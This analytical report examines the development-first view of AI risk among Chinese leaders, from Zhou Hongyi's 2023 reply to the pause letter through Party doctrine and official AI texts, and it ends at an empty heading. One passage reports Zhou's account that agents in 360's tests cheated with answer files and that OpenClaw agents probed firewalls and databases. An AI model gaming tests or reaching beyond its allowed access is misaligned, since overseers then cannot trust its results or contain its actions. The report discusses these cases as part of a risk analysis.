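# "Not developing is the greatest insecurity": the development-first view of AI risk among Chinese AI leaders

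## The phrase, who said it, and what "security" means in it

On 30 March 2023 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, wrote on the social network Weibo that not developing large AI models was the greatest risk to security. He was replying to an open letter whose signatories wanted a six-month pause in the most advanced AI training. His sentence sums up the development-first view that lagging in AI is a greater danger to China than AI itself, so development should take priority over precaution. Some Chinese executives, officials and scientists share that view. Some also believe that talk of catastrophe is premature, is Western hype, or serves to slow China down.

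### The pause letter and Zhou's reply

The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the "pause letter". The institute, which researches technological risks to humanity, dated it 22 March, and the press began covering it a week later. The signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model the American company OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to last at least six months, to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

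The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and "loss of control of our civilization". Their request was narrower than those worries suggest, because they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay in use.

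Zhou responded the day after the first press reports. He wrote that he was in the security business himself but firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", as translated in Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). He argued that GPT would set off an industrial revolution bigger than the invention of the internet and raise productivity, which would make nations more competitive, so China had to catch up. He said Chinese companies, including his own, would realistically need about two years to reach the level of GPT-4. "It's too early to worry about the risks," he said. He also thought that the evolution of AI no longer depended on any individual's will, and that people working with machines would become a "Homo sapiens 2.0". Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry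 about risks*, reported the same reasoning for the state newspaper's English readers.

Other parts of the post fit less well with its headline. Zhou thought it was too early to worry, yet he predicted that the versions from GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might even evolve into a new species, as Jiang quoted in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. Zhou added that nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges that AI would bring.

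He also said that a moratorium would not hinder China, and he was right. If Chinese firms were two years behind GPT-4, a six-month halt on anything above GPT-4 would not have restricted them and would have given them time to catch up. In practice, the signatories had not asked China to stop developing. Zhou's famous sentence is better read as a reply to the general idea that danger is a reason to hold back than as a reply to the letter. Opposition to the pause was not limited to China. The American AI scientist Andrew Ng called it "a terrible idea", while several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong backed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

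Zhou had a business interest on both sides of the question. His company, which he co-founded in 2005, made its name with antivirus software. It was also building a language model, Smart Brain, which it then added to its whole range of products. In May 2023, in China Daily's *360 Security Group founder*, he forecast that every Chinese city and government department would have its own large model, which would create a large market for companies selling them. A year later he told China Daily that AI-assisted attacks had made traditional defences inadequate, and announced that customers who bought standard 360 products would get the company's security model free. Calls to build AI fast help the company sell models and warnings about AI's dangers help it sell security products, so his commercial interest gives no simple rule for deciding which of his remarks to discount.

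### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word in Zhou's sentence is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Context usually makes clear which is meant. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, protection against contamination and accident, while *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, protection against people who mean harm. *Shengwu anquan* covers both laboratory leaks and biological weapons, so English translators tend to render it as "biosafety and biosecurity". The meaning of *rengong zhineng anquan*, AI *anquan*, is often unclear even in context. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. The term can refer to extreme risks from future systems, protecting a model against hackers, or keeping politically sensitive material out of its output. Sheehan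 notes that Chinese regulators were concerned with content when they first required "safety/security evaluations" of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

China Daily (2023) translated Zhou as saying that not developing the technology "poses the greatest insecurity". The signatories of the pause letter had asked whether a technology was safe, and Zhou answered that a nation without it would be insecure. His sentence makes little sense as a claim about safety in the signatories' sense, since a model that nobody builds cannot escape anybody's control. His talk of productivity and competitiveness suggests reading it as a claim about national strength, which makes it a serious argument, but about a different danger. Both dangers could be real at once. Zhou did not coin the phrase. Sheehan describes it as a long-standing phrase in the Communist Party, and it draws on the party's doctrine on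 development and security.

In this report, catastrophic risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or humanity's permanent loss of power, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system; a system is controllable, in the technical sense, as long as they can. A controllability warning is a public claim that future AI may escape human control and that action is needed now. Such warnings usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

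"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) also has a political meaning in China. For years senior leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan concludes from the context that they mostly had national security and sovereign control in mind, with the state in command of the technology and foreigners unable to cut it off. Zhou and his company, 360, used the word in both senses within eight days. On 4 March 2026 he urged support for Chinese-made chips so that the supply chain would be "independent and controllable", according to *【兩會焦點】周鴻禕：聚焦人工智能「六力模型」建設，推動智能體規模應用* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. On 11 March 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】360集團發布OpenClaw安全部署指南，提出「先可控、再提效」原則* (2026) covered 360's guide to deploying OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer. The guide's principle was "control first, then efficiency", and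 control meant running the program in an isolated container with as few permissions as possible.

A Chinese official who asks for controllable AI may therefore be thinking of chips, censorship, or AI that disobeys people. A science ministry committee used the phrase "always under human control" in 2021, and Xi Jinping took it up in October 2023. That phrase is harder to read as a reference to supply chains.

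### Four claims that travel together

People who reject controllability warnings in China tend to draw on the same four claims. Different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first view | For China, lagging in AI is a greater danger than AI itself | Harm from AI that outweighs the cost of lagging, or precautions that cost little speed |
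| Prematurity claim | It is too early to worry about catastrophic risk | Present systems that already show the dangerous behaviour, or safeguards that take years to build |
| Hype claim | Catastrophe talk inflates the importance of Western AI companies and serves their interests | Warnings from people with nothing to sell, or incidents that outsiders have verified |
| Containment claim | People use risk talk to slow China's development, or it would have that effect | Proposals that bind the leaders and leave the followers free |

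These positions don't logically depend on one another. On the day of Zhou's post, Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the Chinese technology firm iFlytek, told the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business people, that her company did not want "a stop or slowdown" and that nobody could reverse a technology once it had advanced. In the same remarks, reported by China Daily, she called for more effort on AI that is "safe, controllable and benefits human beings". She rejected a pause without suggesting that the worry was premature. Shen Dou of the search company Baidu, speaking at the forum the same day, came closer to Zhou's view, saying that Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much.

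Zhou's own post made the first two claims but, as the press reported it, neither of the others. He expected the pause to leave China unharmed, which is nearly the reverse of the containment claim. Someone can also believe both that American companies exploit the warnings and that the warnings are true, because a company can profit from saying something correct. Refuting the prematurity claim would not refute the development-first view, because someone may accept that the danger is close and still judge that losing the race would be worse.

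The AI leaders discussed here are company heads, officials with a say in AI policy, and senior scientists, and these groups do not have equal influence. Executives dominate much of the American debate, but in China, Sheehan observes, academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them while making policy. Business leaders there, he says, are less eager and less able to steer the debate. Zhou has some political standing as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body that meets every March. Still, his remarks are better evidence of what people in the industry will say publicly than of what the government will do.

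### Where Zhou stands now

Two years after the post, the time he had allowed for catching up with GPT-4, Zhou often talked about risks, but mostly those a security firm can address. In Global Times' *'Using AI to secure AI' in large language model applications* (2025), he called language models a "double-edged sword" and warned that one weak point in a company's AI could trigger "systemic risks in the entire production environment". He also asked regulators to tolerate certain errors and give companies time to correct them, so that more firms could do what the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had done. He wanted policies to support leading firms that sell "security plus AI", such as his own.

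The pattern continued in 2026. In a March interview, summarised in the Hong Kong agency 經濟通's *【兩會焦點】周鴻禕：將推出「360安全龍蝦」，解決OpenClaw安裝門檻高、安全風險等問題* (2026), he praised OpenClaw as a great innovation, listed its security risks, and announced a 360 product to remove them. Later that month, on stage with the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, he forecast ten billion AI agents, programs that act on their own, and called them "new species", echoing his 2023 remarks. He also said that people who could not manage agents might become appendages of AI, according to 世界新聞網's *360集團周鴻禕：未來全球將誕生百億個「龍蝦」智能體*. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said AI competition had entered a stage of deployment and *anquan*, according to the headline of 界面's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026).

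His fullest statement is a nearly two-hour conversation with a co-founder of the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), which the outlet published on 14 October 2026 as *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI: at the end lies security, not energy"). He no longer says it is "too early to worry". He said that AI's loss of control is certain and only the size of the harm is unknown. He pointed out that language models have become agents that can press buttons and run production lines, and that some models, such as Mythos from the American company Anthropic, find software flaws faster and better than people do. Developers can also distil a hacker's experience into an agent and copy it a thousand times. Laboratories are working on AI that improves itself, which he expects to outrun human understanding, though he granted that no mature method exists yet.

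He blamed training. Developers reward a model for reaching its goal, he said, and a strong enough goal overrides the moral rules they add afterwards. In 360's own tests, he said, an agent that found the answers in another folder would always use them to cheat. He also said that OpenClaw agents on an internal network probed firewalls and tried to operate databases. These are his own accounts, and his company sells protection against such behaviour, but many safety researchers would recognise the mechanism. His view has changed since 2023, when his forecast was about machines becoming conscious. He now calls it a mistake to think that a machine without consciousness cannot harm people.

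Zhou's word "certain" sounds more alarming than he meant it to. He compared AI to a pet. An escaped mouse and an escaped tiger are both out of control, but only the tiger endangers its owner. He doubted that today's systems would cause the worst outcomes, but accepted that many of the current stories could come true within two or three years. What he calls loss of control includes small, recoverable failures, so someone could accept his claim without believing in catastrophic risk.

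In the same conversation he made the two accusations that were missing from the reports of his 2023 post. He said American laboratories exaggerate the danger, so much that a company is embarrassed to claim AGI if it has not reported a model running wild. He also said they are speeding up their own work while calling for a slowdown, and that they want rules so strict that latecomers cannot catch up, much as nuclear powers want non-proliferation. By his account, they also want Washington to sanction China harder and slow its open-source models. He noted that Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had both objected, which makes a concerted American plan harder to believe. But he disagreed with those in China who dismiss the whole subject as "Star Wars 2.0", a reference to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s that, by a common account, lured the Soviet Union into ruinous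 spending. He found their view partly reasonable but one-sided, because the danger was "not a lie".

Zhou now takes the risk more seriously, which is consistent with his first argument. He had called worry premature because China was two years behind. Jiemian's *360 releases Smart Brain* reports him already saying at the product's launch that Chinese models were gaining on GPT-4 far faster than expected, and by October 2026 he considered them at least on the verge of joining the world's best. By his own reasoning, it was then time to worry. His policy has changed much less, and nothing in it requires anyone in China to build more slowly. He proposes more AI as the remedy: models that hunt for flaws, models that defend networks, and overseers that can watch other agents and shut them down, all of which 360 makes. For training, he suggested using American chips until Chinese ones catch up.

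## The Party principle behind the phrase

Sheehan reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers discussing AI often cite the Party saying that Zhou adapted. He translates it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and he thinks it keeps the goal of catching up with the United States among the Party's top priorities. The saying is part of a doctrine about how a government should weigh growth against danger. Party leaders worked out most of that doctrine for the economy and foreign policy, and later applied it to AI.

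### Where the words come from

Sheehan gives no date or author for the saying, and the origin of its exact wording remains unclear. Xi Jinping used a similar phrase in 2014, when he told a summit of Asian governments that "development is the greatest security" (发展就是最大安全), as quoted in People's Daily (2025). Sun Yeqing, a professor at the Shanghai Party School, later described development as the "master key" in Xi's thinking about security. Zhou's version, which states Xi's sentence in the negative, may come from that speech or may be older.

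The idea behind the phrase is older. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, who had opened China's economy, rallied the Party around the slogan "Development is the fixed principle." His successor Jiang Zemin made it an official tenet in 1997 and added that the key to all of China's problems lay in its own development. This history comes from *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State* (2023), an annotated translation by the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that studies Party documents.

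Officials and scientists were pairing security with development in discussions of technology well before ChatGPT. In a speech on cybersecurity in April 2016, Xi said China had handled the relationship between the two correctly while building an internet with 700 million users. That November Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that security and development should advance together in big data. He wanted China to build up the industry on condition that the data stayed secure, which is nearly the reverse of Zhou's emphasis. Diplomats have put more emphasis on development. According to Xinhua's *Development holds key to unraveling global security crisis*, China's envoy to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, urged governments to seek lasting peace through development.

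The exact phrase appeared on the theory page of People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, on 20 October 2025. Li Fei and Huang Jing of Xiamen University wrote that nothing else is possible without security and stability, then that development guarantees security and "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). They were discussing economic and security policy as a whole, from supply chains to food safety, and mentioned AI only in passing. An article by two academics does not commit the leadership, but it shows that people can use the phrase in a Party newspaper without causing offence. It also means that the phrase's authority doesn't rest on anyone's judgement about AI.

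### Two wings, two wheels

The official principle is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), though some translators write "integrating". Xi introduced it in 2014 at a conference on foreign affairs, and the Party adopted it slowly. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, the phrase at first appeared only in security documents and in the security sections of broader ones. The 2016 five-year plan did not include it, and many economic officials kept calling development the Party's "first priority". In October 2020 the Central Committee, the Party's leading body of a few hundred members, endorsed the principle for economic planning. The five-year plan published in 2021 devoted a section to it.

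Xi wanted to give security a higher priority. The Party had organised its work around economic growth for three decades, and the center's editors describe the change as a campaign to "dethrone" development. Chen Wenqing, who then headed China's main intelligence agency as Minister of State Security, was one of its promoters. In a December 2020 essay, he called development the Party's top priority but also wrote that neither development nor security could come at the expense of the other. He reconciled the two statements by treating development and security as parts of one thing, like the two wheels of a cart or the two wings of a bird. The editors found his argument partly self-serving, since the principle gave officials like Chen a place in economic planning.

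The principle was meant to correct an excessive faith in growth, but people who say that not developing is the greatest insecurity use the language of security to defend something close to the old priority. That may be part of the slogan's appeal. Security has become a higher political priority, so it is safer to present an argument for growth as an argument for security.

The Party's propaganda department and the office of its National Security Commission explained the principle to ordinary officials in a 150-page manual, *The Total National Security Paradigm: A Study Outline*. The manual went to Party committees across the country in early 2022. Its chapter on development and security, which the Center for Strategic Translation published in English as *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, used the same image of two wings and two wheels. The chapter said that economic development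 "is still our essential and foundational work" but "not everything". Using development to advance security was no longer enough, it said, and officials now also had to use security to protect development.

The image of a cart that needs both wheels, development and security, does not tell an official how much money or delay to accept for the sake of either one. People with very different priorities can therefore claim the same doctrine, as long as they don't openly reject development or security.

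The manual is more definite about technology, though, and supports the development-first view. It describes foreign inputs that other governments could cut off as "strangleholds" and as the "Achilles' heel" of China's economy; the translators give semiconductors as an example. It calls scientific innovation a "matter of our survival" and warns that without it China would lose in global competition. Officials who learned the doctrine from this manual would find it natural to see a lag in AI as a security failure.

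The reasoning works well for the danger the writers had in mind. If a foreign government can cut off the supply of chips, making more chips at home reduces the danger. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a danger that the technology itself creates, because building more of the technology may increase that danger.

### When the two pull apart

In *理论视野下的安全与发展* (roughly, "Security and development from a theoretical perspective"), Jie Dalei of Peking University described three relations between security and development that are possible in theory. He was not writing about AI, but his distinctions help show how much the slogan leaves out.

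Development and security may strengthen each other. Wealth is the basis of national power, and economic life would be impossible in the lawless "state of nature" that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined. The slogan describes only this mutually reinforcing relationship. Jie remarks that if development and security did nothing but strengthen each other, there would be nothing to coordinate.

Development and security may also compete for limited resources. The Soviet Union put too much into arms and heavy industry during the Cold War, and in Jie's view this eventually caused it grave trouble. He sees a similar conflict between resilience and efficiency. Spare capacity and domestically made parts protect an economy against shocks, but an efficient economy relies on specialisation and keeps nothing spare. Each further investment in either goal brings less benefit, so it rarely makes sense for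 a country to put everything into one. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides how many chips and engineers to assign to testing its current model instead of training the next one.

Finally, the relation between development and security changes over time and as other countries respond. When a country becomes strong, others may feel threatened, fairly or not, and try to hold back its development, so its pursuit of security ends up damaging its growth. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jie adds that a country's idea of security tends to expand with its power. In 1821 John Quincy Adams wanted the United States to stay out of Europe's conflicts. By the 1940s Franklin Roosevelt thought American security required a favourable world around it, and in 2005 George W. Bush set out to end tyranny abroad. A country can therefore feel less secure even as it grows stronger.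 If Jie's argument applies to AI, a rapid Chinese advance could provoke more of the foreign restrictions that made China want to catch up.

In an April 2022 speech, Wang Jisi, another scholar at Peking University, pointed out that growth can create dangers of its own (*Wang Jisi on The Relationship Between National Security and Other National Objectives*, 2025). Fast growth in poor countries can raise the risk of unrest, because the early gains tend to go to a privileged few. Japan and Germany grew quickly before the Second World War, and their new wealth fed the ambitions that ruined them. In China, by one estimate he cited, pollution has cost as much as 5 to 6 percent of GDP a year. An AI system that escaped human control would also be a harm caused by development. Wang's main concern, however, was that wealth is limited while the demand for security is not, so a country has to limit what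 it does in the name of security.

Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, made a similar point more sharply. He warned fellow economists in a speech about a trap he called "pan-securitization". Pearls and Irritations republished the speech in November 2024 as *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. Zhang suggested that whenever China concentrated on development, the American government might create geopolitical tension to turn China's attention to security. He compared this to "Star Wars", and some Chinese sceptics now make the same comparison with warnings about AI. Zhang said China must not sacrifice development for security, because "for a large developing country like China, development is the greatest security".

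He was arguing that fear of foreign rivals could lead China to neglect its economy, as his proposals show. He wanted more technological cooperation with other countries, a service sector open to private companies, help for poorer households, and a single national market without regional barriers. His argument did not concern safety tests for AI, and someone could accept all of it and still want strict tests.

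Less than a year later the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, adopted what looks like the opposite of Zhang's rule against sacrificing development for security. At its meeting of 29 August 2025 it told officials to hold to the "bottom line" that development must not come at the expense of *anquan*. Yet two months later Li and Huang included both the Politburo's rule and the slogan in a People's Daily article and saw no conflict between them.

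The two meanings of *anquan* make the slogan easier to reconcile with the Politburo's rule, since the slogan is mainly about national strength. When Li and Huang returned to the rule near the end of their article, they connected it with putting people's lives first, which suggests they meant protection against accidents and disasters. A government can consistently believe that the country must grow strong and that no factory may endanger its workers for that purpose. For AI, it therefore matters whether the Party sees the technology mainly as a source of national strength or also as a possible threat to people's lives. Official texts since 2023 contain both ideas.

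### Official texts on AI, 2023 to 2026

Two months after Zhou's post, on 30 May 2023, Xi chaired a meeting on national security. According to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), the participants discussed the need to protect political security and "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Placing AI beside political security and internet data suggests they were thinking at least partly of information the Party wants to control. A Beijing newspaper reported that officials were also to assess potential risks, take precautions and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, none of which implied that it was too early to worry about AI.

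That October Xi presented the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government's view of how countries should manage AI together. It covers more dangers than the May meeting did. The Initiative warns that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, and it names disinformation, interference in other countries' politics, misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, theft of personal data, and discrimination. It also asks governments, especially those of major powers, to be cautious about military AI. On loss of control, it goes beyond the general promise to keep AI always under human control, and calls for a system that tests AI and grades its risks, and for developers to make their systems easier to explain, predict and audit.

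The initiative explicitly gives development and security equal weight (并重). It also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes blocs, monopolies and supply restrictions that obstruct others' progress. It endorses using AI technology to guard against AI's risks, which is what Zhou's company sells. It does not say what should happen if a system fails its tests, or whether a developer should ever have to wait.

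The Party's next major statement came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy about every five years. It called, in a brief clause, for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The clause doesn't define the danger, but it appears under public security, in a list that includes disaster relief, food and drug safety, and protection against biological hazards. From this placement, and because the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, Sheehan concluded that here they meant large-scale threats to the public.

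Later explanations left the matter less clear. An official guide to the decision mentioned AI's effects on jobs, privacy and international relations. An opinion article in People's Daily came much closer to safety researchers' concerns, calling for "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models that people can control. Sheehan considers the evidence mixed. Even so, the position of the clause counts against a strong reading of the slogan, because a government inspects food and medicine while those industries grow rather than waiting until they have caught up with foreign competitors.

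Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, treated the balance between development and security as unsettled when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Bailey and Lin (2025), in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, a report for the French news agency AFP, quoted him as saying that AI's risks had drawn wide attention and that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance the two. In their account, he was more specific about what was holding AI back, naming the shortage of chips and computing power and warning that monopolies and controls could limit AI to a few countries and companies. The reporters mentioned misinformation, unemployment and loss of control as common worries but did not attribute that list to Li.

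Li Fei and Huang Jing followed the Third Plenum when they set out the general doctrine in People's Daily that October. They listed AI safety among the tasks of disaster prevention, in the same sentence as cybersecurity and natural hazards such as floods, forest fires and earthquakes. The article that contains the slogan therefore also treats AI as something the state must protect the public from.

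In the latest of these texts, published in the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* in April 2026, Chen Yixin took a different view of the danger but restated the same principle. Chen Yixin, who now holds Chen Wenqing's former post as Minister of State Security, explained that the Central Committee had made it one of the guiding principles for the five-year plan that runs to 2030 (Chen, 2026). He repeated the two wings, the two wheels and the demand for equal emphasis, and copied a sentence word for word from his predecessor's 2020 essay: security without development cannot last, and development without security cannot continue. Like his predecessor, he put both at the top, calling development the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority".

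Chen discussed AI in his survey of the external challenges facing China. He wrote that great-power competition over technology had reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". He cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI had helped to identify targets and support decisions, as a demonstration of what AI could do to warfare and even to human civilisation. The danger in that passage is that hostile states will use AI better than China does. If that is the main danger, faster development is an obvious response, so Chen's account of AI fits the slogan better than the earlier documents do.

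Each writer stressed the dangers that fell within his own responsibilities. The 2023 initiative was addressed to foreign governments, the Third Plenum dealt with domestic policy, and Chen's ministry handles spies and foreign threats. The sequence is therefore not a steady move away from worry about control. The differences still matter in practice, because officials reading these texts could come away with quite different ideas of what they are supposed to prevent.

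### One permitted reading

The official texts do not put development first in every conflict, and neither did the government in its early treatment of generative AI. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, and Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, examined several Chinese texts from that period in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. Creemers found that managing risk came first, especially where undesirable content or national security was involved, and wrote that companies had to bear much of the responsibility as a cost of doing business. Arcesati described "cumbersome" obligations, down to technical standards meant to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Officials imposed these burdens because they considered the political danger serious enough to justify them, so they did not believe that slower development was always the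 greatest insecurity.

The slogan is one permitted reading of official policy. The policy itself asks for equal weight on development and *anquan*, and since August 2025 it has forbidden development at the expense of *anquan*. The slogan is still consistent with Party doctrine, since Xi has said much the same in a positive form and the Party's newspaper has published the exact words. The doctrine supports people who use the slogan to argue that China must not fall behind in AI. It gives less support to the further argument, which Zhou made in 2023, that worry about AI can wait. The Central Committee asked for safety oversight in 2024 without waiting for China to overcome its shortage of chips and computing power, which the country's leaders still acknowledged a year later.

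The principle gives equally little support to anyone who wants China to slow down. Neither the demand for equal weight nor the image of the cart contains a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Officials applying the principle have to decide that themselves, and their answer will depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they think China would lose by waiting.

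## The argument that falling behind is the greater danger

Zhou packed the development-first view into a few sentences on social media. Spelled out, his argument has four premises:

1. AI will decide how productive and powerful countries are.
2. A country that lags in AI becomes insecure.
3. That insecurity is a greater danger than AI itself.
4. Precaution costs development.

The conclusion is that China should not slow down for the sake of precaution. Some people who argue this way are worried about a weak economy, some about dependence on foreign technology, and some about military inferiority. The premises are much more convincing for some of these weaknesses than for others.

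### Productivity and power

Zhou meant economic weakness, since his post was about productivity and, in Liu's account, global competitiveness. Science ministry officials had used similar terms a month earlier, when they promised strong support for AI as a new engine of growth, according to Global Times.

After ChatGPT appeared, scholars at Huaqiao University argued in *A Reshaped World?* that leadership in AI will shape the distribution of power among countries, because it affects who sets technical standards, whose productivity grows and who controls information. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena for the great powers, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised a Washington Post report.

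The economic claim is plausible, but it doesn't require China to have the most advanced models. Factories and hospitals gain from AI by using it, and a year-old model may do most of what they need. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university described the industry in roughly these terms at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The expert said that hundreds of smaller companies were competing to sell products with immediate benefits, and that there was some interest in AGI but it wasn't driving Party policy. This is one unnamed expert's view, but if he is right, most of the AI that will make China productive is not the AI that the signatories of the pause letter wanted to halt.

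The military claim depends more on being close to the frontier of AI development. A model that finds flaws in bank and power grid software gives an attacker an advantage until defenders find the same flaws, so a lag of a few months could matter a lot. This is probably the best argument for the premise, although Zhou's 2023 post was about productivity rather than attack and defence.

### From lagging to insecurity

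Chen Yixin's article also makes a good case that a lagging country becomes insecure. He wrote that some countries use their advantages in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology and justify this as protecting national security. The Biden and Trump administrations had both limited exports of key chips to China.

His complaint about technological dependence is well founded. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that countries with a lead will use it against those without one.

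But dependence is different from falling behind. A country that relies on foreign chips can lose its supply even if its models are the best in the world, and making its own chips would leave it much less vulnerable even if its models were a year old. The remedy for dependence is a domestic chip supply, which a country could still build during a pause in training the largest models.

The harm from lagging also seems to have been smaller than the premise suggests. Kulacki, who works for the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that decades of American restrictions have failed to slow China's scientific progress. Some analysts think the restrictions sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. Kulacki admits nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without them.

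Catching up can bring its own insecurity, as Jie argued. He also compared a rising power to people who feel deprived because their expectations have grown faster than their means. If that comparison is fair, how insecure Chinese leaders feel is a poor measure of how much danger they face from being behind.

### Which danger is greater

The development-first view depends mainly on the premise that falling behind is more dangerous than AI itself, which is also the premise its supporters defend least. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He said regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, according to Kanchwala in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The best argument for putting development first is probably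 that the harms of technological weakness are familiar and close, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and experts disagree about whether one will happen.

Losing ground to a rival and losing control of an AI system are different kinds of harm, so ranking them requires estimating how likely each one is and how bad it would be. The double meaning of *anquan* obscures this by making "the greatest insecurity" sound like the top of a single list.

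The word can also hide a gap in precautions. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, examined standards that China's internet regulator had issued that March. The standards require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of the Party's "core socialist values" listed first, and to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. A model could meet these standards without anyone learning much about whether people could stop it if it misbehaved.

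People can also consider falling behind the greater danger and still support precautions against the risks of AI. Zhou told China Daily in March 2024 that he would propose state regulation of AI security. His company, 360, joined an industry pledge on AI safety that December. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals. Sheehan recounts that in 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that a self-improving AGI would be catastrophic unless people took enough countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the state's technical planners have also become more worried about loss of control. So even people who put development first accept some precautions, and they need a reason other than their ranking of the dangers to decide which.

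Another problem with treating this as a choice between two dangers is that loss of control would harm China whoever built the system. A lead in AI would not protect either China or the United States from a model built in the other country that nobody could stop. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that terrorists using AI could threaten both countries, and that a system pursuing aims its makers never intended could one day do grievous harm to humanity. Chen Qingrui made a similar argument against Washington in the state newspaper Global Times, writing in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) that crowning a winner would clearly not make the shared risks of AI disappear.

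Someone who puts development first can reply that if an American system might escape control whatever China does, China needs strong AI of its own for defence. I think this is the best reply, and it is close to what Zhou recommends. But it works only if the defending systems are under control, and it supports defensive work more than training every kind of model as fast as possible. China's speed may also make an American system more likely to escape control, since American politicians cite China's progress as a reason not to slow down.

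### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows what the ranking leaves out. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose China could delay its most advanced models while developers build safeguards. Without the delay, there is a 10% chance of a strategic loss, such as lasting dependence on a rival, that does 100 units of harm, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units. The delay raises the chance of a strategic loss to 14%, and the safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe to 0.5%. Multiplying each chance by the size of the loss gives the expected harm.

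| | Without the delay | With the delay | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic loss (100) | 10% × 100 = 10 | 14% × 100 = 14 | 4 worse |
| Catastrophe (1,000) | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 5 better |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 1 better |

The delay is only just worthwhile. If the original chance of catastrophe were 0.8%, halving it would reduce the expected loss by exactly 4 units, which equals the loss from the delay. China should therefore wait only if the chance is above 0.8%. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, but anyone who uses the slogan to reject a delay is relying on such an estimate, usually without stating it.

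The threshold depends on the other guesses. If a catastrophe did 10,000 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.08%. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1% but the safeguards removed less than 40% of that risk, the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

The slogan can be true even when the delay is a good idea. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.9%, the expected harm is 10 units from lagging and 9 from catastrophe, so lagging is the greater danger. Yet the delay reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by 4.5 units and adds only 4 to the expected harm from lagging. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 2% and safeguards remove only a tenth of it, AI is the greater danger, but the delay isn't worth it. The decision depends on how much the delay changes each danger, while the slogan is only about which danger is larger.

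### Taking more risk from behind

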